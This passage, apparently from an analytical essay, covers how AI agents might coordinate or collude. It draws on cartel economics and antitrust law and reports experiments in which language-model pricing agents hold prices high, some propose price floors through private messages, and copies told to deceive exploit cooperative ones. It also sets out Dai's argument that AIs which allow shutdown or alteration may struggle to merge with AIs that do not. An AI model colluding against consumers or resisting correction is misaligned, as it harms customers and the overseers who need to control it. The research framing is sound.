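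Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After every ten-round match, each copy could study the other's program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of *tit for tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In the second, harder game, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. A player who took the other's coin gained one point, and the other player lost two.

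The researchers used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their payoff drove out both.

These results give only weak support to program equilibrium as a practical tool. The players met repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation even when players can't see each other's code, and their programs relied less on reading code after the first match. The experiment also guaranteed that the displayed code was the code that ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a study by Hutter (2020) in which agents that learned by trial and error failed to cooperate even though they were transparent to each other.

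The experiment also bears on correlated decisions. Every player was a copy of Kimi K2, but copies with selfish or deceptive instructions still exploited the cooperative ones to a moderate degree, so being copies didn't override their instructions. Since no other model took part, the results can't show whether copies cooperate more readily than agents built on different models.

### Reputation and contracts

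People often keep agreements to protect their reputations. Reputation may be harder to use this way among AI agents, because software can copy itself and start again under a new name, while a person has one body and usually one legal identity. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents have no equivalent of the registers that identify people and companies, and that without secure records an agent might erase or falsify its past. They cite a model by Pei (2025) in which players can manipulate their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but can sometimes survive among shorter-lived ones.

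Governments or companies could build the missing registers, and honest trade between AI agents may well require them. Hadfield and Koh also cite Haupt and colleagues (2022), who found that learning agents cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with one another. But records that help an honest buyer avoid a cheat would also help a cartel identify a member that broke its agreement.

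### Replacing two agents with one

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposes a way for AIs to cooperate without checking each other's code indefinitely. He starts with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs, but the owners of the larger company have more trouble getting its managers and staff to act in the owners' interest.

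Two AIs might be able to merge without that trouble by building a third AI that serves both their goals and giving it everything they own and know. Each would need to check the new AI's goals only once, while it is being built, which Dai thinks would be much easier than verifying the code an existing AI is running.

Dai describes the goals as *utility functions*, which give each outcome a score. If the two AIs have functions *U*₁ and *U*₂, the new one maximises a weighted average:

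*U* = *w* × *U*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *U*₂

Suppose two AIs are choosing among three plans. The first AI values them at 10, 7 and 2, and the second at 2, 7 and 10. If they merge into one AI that averages their values with equal weights, the plans score 6, 7 and 6, so the merged AI chooses the second plan.

A merger would remove most of what makes collusion difficult. The merged AI would have no partner to monitor or punish, and no partner could confess, as Christie's did. Dai suggests that minds that can't merge might rewrite themselves to share a combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. He adds that this process could stop when only two groups remained, because there would be no third party to verify the next change.

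Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, challenges the economist Robin Hanson's argument that humans could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they used with humans. That protection depends on the robots needing law to settle their own disputes, and Dai objects that AIs that could merge wouldn't need it. He also argues that an AI that lets people shut it down or alter it couldn't easily merge with one that doesn't, so this safety feature might put it at a competitive disadvantage.

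One objection is that present models have no explicit utility functions to average. Hadfield and Koh report that the evidence conflicts on whether models' preferences are even stable. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that language models behave much like textbook utility maximisers, while Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute that models' preferences are stable and steerable. Even if a model's choices fitted some utility function, its developers might not be able to separate that function from the rest of the network.

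Defenders of the merging argument could reply that engineers can try many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and that competition will favour those that cooperate well. This is plausible for the distant future, but it is no reason to expect systems like today's to merge. Competition can also favour an agent that takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing, unless the others can exclude it.

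### Dividing the gain

The AIs must still agree on the weights before they merge. If *w* is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the three plans score 8.4, 7 and 3.6, and the merged AI picks the first AI's favourite. Both AIs would gain from committing to one plan, but each has a reason to hold out for a better weight. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't show this difficulty because joint silence is the only outcome that both prisoners prefer to joint confession.

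Better enforcement can make some bargains possible. Suppose two countries both know the stronger would win a war nine times out of ten, at a cost of $1 trillion to each side. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with the stronger country winning on nine of the sides. But if the result isn't binding, the stronger country can attack if it loses the roll, which raises the weaker one's chance of being conquered from 90 to 99 percent. The weaker country should refuse unless the result can be enforced. AI agents that could bind themselves could accept such bargains, provided they agreed about the odds.

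AI could also make bargaining harder. Hadfield and Koh point out that it often helps to send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than you are. People who hire a human negotiator have a limited choice of temperaments, but they may be able to give an AI agent whatever preferences they like. If both sides choose a stubborn agent, they may lose a deal that would have benefited them both. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Deng and colleagues (2024) in which language models bargained roughly as game theory predicts, but this result doesn't rule out such a failure.

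### If the ability grows slowly

AI agents' ability to coordinate will probably grow gradually and differ between systems. One reason for optimism is that people may notice early harm and respond while they still control the systems.

That depends on the early harm being visible. Suppose the building inspector earns a reward of 60 for evidence worth 100 to the builder, and *k* is the share of a bribe's value that reaches her. She stays honest as *k* rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but starts taking bribes once it passes 0.6. Her reports look the same at 0.3 and 0.5, so nobody can tell from them that she is getting closer to taking bribes.

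## Cartels and the law against them

Price-fixing is a good first case for the test of rivalry dependence because simple arithmetic gives both the firms' gain and their customers' loss. Suppose customers buy less as the price rises, following *P* = 10 − *Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* is the number of units they buy a year. Suppose also that every firm can make any number of units for 2 each.

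If the firms compete, they undercut one another until the price is 2, and customers buy 8 units. Some of those customers would have paid almost 10. *Consumer surplus* is the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, which here is ½ × 8 × 8 = 32. A cartel earns the most by charging 6. It then sells 4 units at a profit of 4 each, for a total profit of 16, and consumer surplus falls to ½ × 4 × 4 = 8. Customers lose 24, but the firms gain only 16. The other 8 is lost because people who would have paid between 2 and 6 no longer buy.

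If four firms share the profit equally, each earns 4. A member that secretly cuts its price to 5.99 takes all the customers and earns almost 16. Every member has the same reason to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and if they all do, the price falls back to 2.

### Catching a secret discount

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that firms want to collude and asked why they manage it much better in some markets than in others. He thought it depended on how well they could police their agreement. A discount stops being profitable once the other cartel members discover and match it, so a cartel can survive if its members find out quickly who is cheating.

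Suppose that a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about each discount. If *n* customers get discounts, the chance that the rival hears about at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 100 customers and 99.996 percent for 1,000. Stigler therefore predicted that cartel members would keep to the agreed price with small buyers and cheat with large ones, because even a single secret deal with a large buyer is worth making.

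Even if nobody reveals that a cartel member is cheating, its rivals lose customers. But customers also leave for ordinary reasons, so the cartel has to work out whether cheating caused the losses. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game of dice. A player who loses 20 rounds out of 50, when chance would predict 15, may be unlucky, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 should suspect that the die is loaded.

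In one of Stigler's examples, ten firms serve 100 customers, and nine in ten customers normally stay with their supplier. If each firm looks only at its own losses, a cheat can take a little business from each of the other nine and raise its sales by about 50 percent before any of them has good reason to suspect it. If the nine pool their figures, the cheat can gain only about 29 percent. Pooling is not fully reliable, because one of the firms supplying figures may be cheating too.

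Governments that buy by sealed bids can help a cartel when officials open the bids in public, because the cartel then learns exactly who undercut it and by how much. Stigler expected collusion to work best against buyers who report honestly what each seller offered.

He thought the surest ways to prevent cheating were to fix each firm's share of the market or to assign every buyer to one seller. The authorities can easily spot both, so he thought American law pushed cartels towards weaker methods. He admitted that his data on advertising rates, company profits and steel prices did not strongly support the theory.

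### How many firms could hold the price

A firm tempted to cheat also has to think about next year. Let the *discount factor* δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Suppose the *n* members of the cartel all follow a simple rule, which is to charge 6 as long as everyone else has, and to charge 2 for ever once anyone cheats. A loyal member earns 16/*n* in every period, which is worth

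16/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 16 / (*n*(1 − δ)).

A cheat earns 16 once and nothing afterwards. Loyalty pays if 16 / (*n*(1 − δ)) is at least 16, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The cartel's profit cancels out, so its size does not affect the condition. At 5 percent yearly interest, firms that change prices once a year have a δ of 1/1.05, or about 0.952, and up to 21 of them can hold the price at 6. If they change prices weekly, δ is about 0.99906, and the limit is about 1,066 firms.

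Few cartels are anywhere near that size, so impatience rarely stops them, but there are exceptions. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), a study of 81 international cartels, found that members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, although changes in market interest rates made no visible difference.

The calculation also assumes that the other firms notice cheating before the next price change. If they take a year, the limit is 21 firms even when prices change weekly. It falls to four firms if they take five years, and to two if they take ten. Slow detection therefore limits the size of a cartel far more than ordinary impatience does.

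The condition also does not guarantee that firms will reach a price of 6. If everyone expects a price of 2 for ever, no firm gains by charging more, so competition is stable as well. Somebody has to propose the higher price, and the others have to believe that everyone will follow. Real firms, which differ in their costs and ambitions, also have to agree on how much each will sell. These tasks, along with watching for cheats and hiding from the authorities, are a more likely obstacle to human cartels than impatience is.

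### Students in the laboratory

Experiments can show how hard it is for firms to reach a high price without talking to each other. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran markets of two to five firms in which each player chose how much to produce and the price fell as total output rose. They compared the results with the non-cooperative amount, which is what firms would produce if each maximized its own profit given the others' output. In the market above, two firms producing that amount would sell 5⅓ units between them at a price of 4⅔, while a cartel would sell 4 at a price of 6. Huck and colleagues found some collusion in markets with two firms. Groups of three tended to produce the non-cooperative amount, and groups of four or five never colluded.

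When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let players continue for 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually moved towards collusion, but no market of four became permanently collusive.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, tested how talking affects prices. They put 168 students into groups of two, four, six or eight, with each student acting as a firm. In each round, every firm chose a price from 0 to 100, and the cheapest sold 300 units that cost nothing to make. Each part of the experiment lasted at least 20 rounds, and from then on there was a five in six chance of another round after each one. Most groups couldn't communicate in the first part, but in the second the members of every group could chat by typed message for a minute before setting their prices. The table gives the average selling price.

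| Firms in the market | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

The chat was not binding and did not change payoffs, but prices rose in all 24 markets. The repeated-game condition predicts these results badly. If δ is the five in six chance of another round, six firms can only just sustain a high price and eight cannot. Yet prices barely rose above zero in groups of four and six without chat, and averaged 55 in groups of eight with it.

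Fonseca and Normann also ran six markets of four firms with the order reversed, so that firms could chat only in the first part. Prices averaged 89 during the chat and 67 after it ended, though they drifted down. With so few markets, the difference between 67 and the average of 6 in groups that had never talked narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the higher prices, because groups that never talked in either part averaged below 6 throughout. If real firms behave the same way, courts will underestimate a cartel's damage when they compare its prices with those charged after it ended.

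The students had a much easier job than most executives. Their firms were identical, they could see every price after each round, and nobody could fine them. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how much talking helps firms collude than about how high prices would go in a real industry.

### The cartels that investigators found

Levenstein and Suslow studied cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted at least seven. They had an average of 7.4 members, although one shipping cartel had 35. Cheating was common, but it was the main cause of collapse in only six cases.

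Their members worked hard to keep it that way. Eighty percent of the cartels exchanged figures on sales, output or prices. Cartonboard producers sent theirs to Fides, a trust company in Zurich, which returned industry totals. Hoffmann-La Roche could track its Japanese partner in the vitamin B2 cartel through Japan's export statistics, because no other member produced there. Eighty percent of the cartels also divided up territories or customers, which Stigler thought was too easy for the authorities to detect. That may be partly why these cartels ended up in the sample.

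A third of the cartels had a formal scheme for compensating members that sold less than their quota, usually by having members that sold more than theirs buy from them. These cartels were less likely to break up on their own. Only 19 percent of the cartels punished a member, and those were more likely to fall apart. The punishment may have resulted from the trouble rather than caused it, since it often followed quarrels over the cartel's terms.

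Almost 80 percent of the cartels ended when the authorities intervened, but the sample included only cartels that the authorities had caught, so this figure may overstate the law's effect. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), an earlier survey of many studies, found that new competitors and failures of bargaining were the most frequent causes of collapse. For example, Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel gave up. The survey also found that many cartels collapsed within a year, while others lasted for decades.

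Nobody knows how well discovered cartels represent the rest. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates of the share of cartels that authorities uncover fall between 10 and 33 percent, though some rest on old data. Cartels that fail within months may never attract attention, which raises the measured average lifespan, but investigators often can't prove how early a cartel began, which lowers it. Tougher enforcement can even raise the average age of discovered cartels, because the weakest collapse first and the sturdier ones remain to be caught.

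A list of convicted cartels may leave out the firms that find collusion easiest, and so understate collusion in the most concentrated industries. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, argue that firms have less reason to form a cartel when they can already keep prices high without one. In the chat experiment, talking raised the price by about 75 in markets of four firms but only 43 in markets of two, because pairs had already reached a price of 50 without talking.

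### What the law punishes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between firms, decisions by their trade associations and *concerted practices* that restrict competition. A concerted practice doesn't require an agreement. Firms that tell each other their pricing plans and then act on what they've learned can be guilty of one.

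Both laws leave a large gap, because they generally allow rivals to copy each other's prices as long as there is no agreement or contact between them. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road, for example, can read each other's signs and match each other's prices for years. The usual defence is that a firm can't help knowing what its rivals charge, and a court would struggle to tell it how to set prices as though it didn't.

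Economic theory gives the distinction less support, because the condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n* is the same whether or not the firms have talked. Harrington (2011) partly defends the distinction in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*. In his model, firms know that their rivals will at least match a price increase, but not who should raise prices first or by how much. Prices rise, but stay below the best price the firms could have sustained together. The experiments also support the distinction, at least for four or more firms, which achieved almost no collusion until they could talk.

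Companies can signal their pricing plans to each other without meeting in secret. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe a case in which the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements. The Commission imposed no fines, but it made the companies stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

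### Leniency and the trucks cartel

Because a case against a cartel usually requires proof of an agreement, the most useful witness is often a member of the cartel. *Leniency* gives immunity or a reduced penalty to the first member that reports it. The United States revised its programme in 1993 to guarantee that firms that came forward before an investigation began would avoid fines, and their executives would avoid prison. Levenstein and Suslow cite a Justice Department official's estimate that applications then rose from about one a year to two a month. The European Commission introduced its own programme in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002.

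In 2016 the Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating the prices of medium and heavy trucks and delaying the passing on of emissions-related costs. Idowu and colleagues recount that MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Without MAN's evidence, the Commission might never have been able to impose that fine. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got smaller reductions that depended on when they came forward and how much they helped.

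Immunity doesn't always make confession attractive. Suppose two firms split a cartel profit of 16 a year equally, a convicted firm pays a fine of 40, and the authorities have a one in five chance of convicting both without a confession. If both stay silent, each firm's expected fine is 8. But the cartel has a four in five chance of surviving, and at 5 percent interest a profit of 8 a year forever is worth 168. Silence is therefore worth 0.8 × 168 − 8, or about 126, to each firm, while confessing and going back to competition is worth 0.

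If the cartel is about to collapse anyway, each firm does better to confess, because silence costs 8 on average and saves nothing. A firm also does better to confess if it thinks its partner is about to, because the cartel is then finished and the slower firm pays 40.

Levenstein and Suslow give an example that fits this reasoning well. Rhône-Poulenc, in trouble over its part in the vitamins cartels, gave the Commission evidence of a cartel in methionine but didn't mention another in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large producer, had refused to join, while the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the entire world market. Similarly, Shell reported the wax cartel a month after a meeting at which its members had failed to agree on prices.

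Leniency still ends some long-lived cartels. Those in the sample that broke up through amnesty applications had lasted 10.3 years on average. But leniency can backfire if it is too generous to firms that apply late. Levenstein and Suslow cite work by Giancarlo Spagnolo showing that partial reductions in fines can make collusion easier to sustain.

### If firms could agree freely and in secret

The firms in the example would charge 6 if they could make a binding agreement at no cost, and their customers would lose 24 a year. Competition on price is therefore a rivalry-dependent check. The law is supposed to protect customers when that check fails, but much of its protection comes from making cooperation harder. Courts won't enforce a cartel's contracts, so the members have to enforce their agreements themselves. The authorities look for the fixed shares and side payments that would make this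 easy, and they offer leniency to a member that reports the others.

Fear of punishment also affects how firms talk. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* reports an experiment in which players were less likely to discuss price-fixing openly when they could be punished for it, and average prices were lower when the talk was less explicit.

Without disloyal members to rely on, investigators would have to find the evidence themselves. The largest group in Levenstein and Suslow's sample, 29 of the 81 cartels, ended through official action that didn't begin with an amnesty application, an earlier case or a customer's complaint. But whistleblowers prompted several of those investigations, including the ones into lysine and citric acid.

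Larger fines could make up for some of the lost evidence. A cartel that expects to earn 16 a year for seven years would make 112, ignoring interest. If it has a one in five chance of being caught, a fine of 560 removes the expected gain. If perfect loyalty and secrecy cut that chance to one in twenty, the fine has to be 2,240, which is twenty times the cartel's total gain, and many firms would go bankrupt before paying it.

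New competitors can protect customers even if the existing firms keep colluding, as the makers of vitamin B6 discovered. But a cartel that can make agreements easily can invite the newcomers to join. Suppose it costs each firm 1 a year to stay in business. New firms could keep joining until the cartel had 16 members and its profit of 16 only covered their costs, while customers still paid 6. Newcomers help customers only if they prefer to undercut the cartel, or if the cartel can't reach an agreement with them.

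Customers have the least legal protection when firms can coordinate prices without talking. The silent groups of four students were free to charge up to 100, but they averaged 6 because they couldn't coordinate. If four real firms reached a price of 81 just by watching one another, they would generally not have broken the law.

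## What pricing agents have done in experiments and markets

Firms that let software set their prices may be able to keep prices high without talking to one another, and the law generally allows this. Economists have tested this with learning algorithms and, more recently, with language models. Some of these programs keep prices well above the competitive level even in markets of four firms, where human players who don't communicate almost never do. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer affects how easily a competitor could bring prices down.

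### Learning by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) let two simple programs set the prices of competing firms. The programs used *Q-learning*, a method much older than today's language models. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a situation and a price. In this experiment, the situation was the pair of prices that the firms had charged in the previous period. Each entry estimates how much profit the firm will make, now and later, if it charges that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

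new entry = (1 − *a*) × old entry + *a* × (profit just earned + δ × best entry for the new situation)

Here *a* sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the discount factor. The program usually charges the price with the best entry, but sometimes it tries one at random in case it is better. It tries random prices less often over time.

Nobody told the programs how customers would respond to prices or asked them to cooperate, and they couldn't exchange messages. In most versions of the experiment, they still earned between 70 and 90 percent of the extra profit that a cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both prices returned to their earlier levels over the next few periods. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calls this pattern of punishment and return the signature of tacit collusion.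 The punishment is milder than one in which a cartel responds to a single act of cheating by charging the competitive price forever.

The programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. At one price change a day, 400,000 periods would take about 1,100 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation instead, but the simulation would have to resemble the real market and the real competitors. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) adds that competitors can easily exploit these programs, which is another reason for firms not to buy them.

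### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals.

In places with just two competing stations, margins (the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost) didn't change when only one station adopted the pricing software. When both adopted it, margins rose, by 28 percent according to the 2020 version of the study. The increase began about a year after the second station adopted it.

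Better demand forecasting would not explain this pattern well, because it should have helped stations whose rival had no software and stations with no local rival. Assad and colleagues found no increase for stations without a rival. The year-long delay also suggests that the programs, or the people who adjusted them, took time to learn. But nobody outside the software companies saw the code, so the study can't show whether the software punished price cuts.

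Evidence from other industries is harder to interpret. Adams and colleagues (2026), cited by Fish and colleagues, found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That could be a sign of collusion, or the software may have become better at estimating how much each customer was willing to pay.

### Language models with instructions to make money

Language models need no special training to set prices, which removes one of the main obstacles to using learning algorithms. Fish and colleagues placed two GPT-4 agents in the same market Calvano and colleagues had used. Each unit cost 1 to make, competing firms would have charged 1.47, and a cartel 1.92. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or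 that its competitor was also a program.

The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. One version included a reminder not to do anything that undermined profitability. The other included a note that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second version. They were even higher with the first, and sometimes exceeded the cartel price. A lawyer checking either version for signs of price-fixing would probably have approved it.

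A third version told the agents that early profit was better than late profit. In theory, impatient firms should find it harder to collude, but the average price hardly moved. The agents also mentioned price wars more often in their notes than agents given the second version did. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play down its importance, led the agents to dwell on it in their reasoning.

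When the experiment was repeated in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions, the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so a much more capable model still charged well above the competitive price. GPT-4 agents also bid low in auctions, at the seller's expense. Two bidders who valued an item equally each made an average profit of 11.5 percent of its value when told that lower bids meant higher profits, but only 0.6 percent when told that higher bids won more auctions.

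Firms can also collude by dividing up products instead of fixing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin and colleagues set up two firms that could both make the same two products, each making a different one more cheaply than its competitor. The agents running the firms chose quantities and couldn't communicate. According to Lee's account of the study, each firm withdrew from the product its competitor made more cheaply.

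This kind of withdrawal is weaker evidence of harm than a high price, because some of the firms' gain comes from avoiding waste. Suppose customers buy each product according to *P* = 10 − *Q*, and each firm makes its better product for 2 a unit and the other for 4. If both firms sell both products and each chooses the quantities that maximise its own profit, together they sell 4⅔ units of each product at 5⅓. If each withdraws from its worse product, the remaining firm sells 4 units at 6. Customers then lose about 2.9 on each product, while the firms gain slightly more, about 3.1, because the cheaper producer now makes everything.

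In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) ran a small test of the same kind with Google's Gemini. Agents with instructions about efficiency divided the market after two rounds, while agents with instructions to dominate their competitor had only partly divided it after five. Each version ran for just ten rounds, so the difference could easily be chance.

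### More firms and different models

Two identical agents are an easy case for collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested harder cases in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how far prices ended above the competitive level.

| Firms in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 patient agents | 22% |
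| 3 patient agents | 36% |
| 4 patient agents | 11% |
| 5 patient agents | 3% |
| 1 patient agent and 1 short-sighted agent | 10% |
| 2 agents, only one with full price data | 7% |
| 1 patient agent and 1 Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| 1 larger and 1 smaller patient agent | 21% |

Competition pushes the price lower when there are more firms, so a group that manages to collude can raise it further, which helps explain the high figure for three firms. But three agents took longer than two to reach a stable price, and five never sustained a high price.

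Differences in patience, access to data and type of program all weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model held the high price and the smaller one followed it.

Lee tested four firms using the cheapest models from four developers, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods, with no communication between the firms. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three charged the cartel price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, so each firm had a strong incentive to cheat.

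| Market | Average price | Share of a cartel's extra profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Competition* | 1.33 | 0% | 1.02 |
| *Cartel* | 2.05 | 100% | 0.36 |
| Four Claude firms | 1.91 | 79% | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini firms | 2.29 | 72% | 0.24 |
| Four DeepSeek firms | 1.51 | 24% | 0.86 |
| Four GPT firms | 2.62 | −15% | 0.29 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 0.35 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 0.98 |

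Without communicating, four copies of Claude captured most of the extra profit a cartel would earn. Fonseca and Normann's groups of four students, who also did not communicate, captured far less. Keppo and colleagues' agents did much worse with four firms, so the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the number of competitors.

Unlike the students, the copies didn't need anyone to raise the price first, because they all chose the same high price at once. Every Gemini agent in every run opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude agent at 2.50. This is a simple case of correlated decisions. Competition then brought the price down for about 30 periods, until the agents almost stopped changing it.

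But matching decisions can also leave all the firms worse off. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini agents, the price stuck at 3.00, where so few customers bought that each firm earned less than half what it would have under competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable, cooperative outcome. The GPT agents' prices drifted upwards and never settled. Their customers paid more than they would have paid a cartel, although the firms gained nothing.

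Mixing the models did not reliably protect customers. A market with two Gemini and two Claude firms came very close to a full cartel, while one with a firm from each developer was almost competitive. Lee also reports an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of models from different companies divided markets about as much as pairs of identical ones. A regulator that only required variety might therefore achieve little. Lee also expects the ranking of the models to change as companies replace them.

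The models that kept the price high did not earn the most from it. When Gemini and DeepSeek firms shared a market, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. Customers gradually switched to the DeepSeek firms, which made more profit, and the Gemini firms rarely responded. A court that held the firm leading the price increase responsible would often punish the one that gained least.

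### Agents that can send messages

Most of these experiments prevented the agents from communicating. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an auction in which agents could send each other private messages. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds, each trying to maximise its own profit. The instructions didn't suggest any use for the messages and allowed agents to stay silent.

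Sellers built on each of the 13 models tested used the channel to propose minimum prices or take turns winning. In one game, an agent built on GPT-4o proposed that it win one round at a price of 70 while the other seller asked for 71, and that they swap places in the next. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the sellers had pushed prices from 66 to 83.

OpenAI's o3 scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegality, based on its logs. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4. These figures need caution because o3 was also one of the 13 models being judged, and the post doesn't compare prices with and without the messages or report how often sellers broke their promises.

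The judge may also have counted ordinary bargaining as collusion. In some games the researchers blocked messages between sellers, so sellers made arrangements with buyers instead. In one, a Claude Opus 4 seller and a buyer agreed on an asking price of 40 and a bid of 64, which set the trade price at 52. The judge scored this 9 out of 10 for collusion. The arrangement may have broken the auction's rules and shut out other traders, but buyers and sellers also agree on prices in ordinary trade.

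The stronger finding is that models that could talk to their competitors proposed price floors without any prompting. Fish and colleagues mention a similar result from Andon Labs (2026), which tests models by having them run simulated vending machine businesses. Those models also used messages to collude.

### Threats, habits and poor learning

Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, argued that legal scholars had overestimated how easily learning algorithms could collude. Most of the evidence came from very simple simulated markets. Real firms' algorithms would have to understand one another, find a way to communicate and commit to cooperating, without the norms and institutions that help people do so. Dorner thought that it was too early to change the law to deal with learning algorithms, but that pricing software shared by several competitors might already justify new rules.

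Other critics doubted that the programs were colluding at all. Suppose two firms in the earlier cartel example each charge 6 and earn 8. If one cut its price to 5, it would sell 5 units and earn 15. But suppose a Q-learning program first tried a price of 5 when its competitor was charging 3. It would sell nothing, record a poor result and rarely try 5 again. Its high price would then come from too little experimenting. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showing that this can produce results that look like collusion. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how the program learned, including whether it took account of what it would have earned at other prices.

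The objection about training time does not hold for language models, since Lee's agents usually settled within 30 periods. The objection about the number of firms holds only in part, since some models kept prices high with four firms. Fish and colleagues also found that high prices persisted despite random changes in demand and differences in product quality. But none of the pricing experiments in this section included new competitors, which human cartels have often failed to keep out.

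The objection about poor learning is still strong, and some newer evidence supports it. Fish and colleagues looked for signs that their agents avoided price cuts because they expected retaliation. They returned to early periods of finished runs and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average, or 0.038 less when the inserted text was about undercutting. The notes affected the price, but by much less than the 0.45 gap between the competitive price and the cartel price.

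The agents retaliated too weakly to justify this caution. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, when one firm cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by only about 0.01 on average in the next period. The estimates imply that even if the first firm kept its price down, the other would eventually lower its price by only about 0.02.

Under Fish and colleagues' demand formula, each firm earns 33.75 if both charge 1.92. A firm that cuts its price to 1.82 earns about 38, and still earns about 37 after its competitor cuts by 0.02, so the cut would have raised its profit. The competitor's response is an average from mostly small price movements, and the agents might have reacted more strongly to a larger cut. On this evidence, though, they were avoiding price wars that probably wouldn't have happened.

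Lee's agents were similarly passive. After the first 30 periods, when a competitor newly undercut them, Gemini agents cut their price in only 22 percent of cases and Claude agents in 18 percent. Habit seems to have kept their prices high more than the threat of retaliation did.

Customers pay the same whether threats or habit keep the price high, but the cause affects how long it is likely to last. A newcomer that undercuts a cartel held together by threats should expect retaliation, while one that undercuts passive agents can take their customers, as DeepSeek did on a small scale. If firms choose the pricing tools that earn the most, passive tools may disappear. More capable models might then compete harder or learn to punish price cuts effectively. The replication with GPT-5.2 doesn't settle which, because it shows only that prices stayed high, not what would have happened to a firm that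 cut them.

### When nobody can prove an agreement

It is unclear how American law treats two firms whose separate agents arrive at a high price without an agreement. The usual objection to punishing such firms is that no court could order them to ignore their competitors' prices. That objection is weaker when software sets the price, because a court can order a firm to change its software. But the court would need to know what change to order, and Fish and colleagues' two sets of harmless-looking instructions show how difficult that could be.

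Prosecutors have had more success when competitors use the same software and supply it with private data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024. According to Jain and Kiran, the department alleged that the software let landlords share sensitive information and align their rents, raising costs for millions of tenants.

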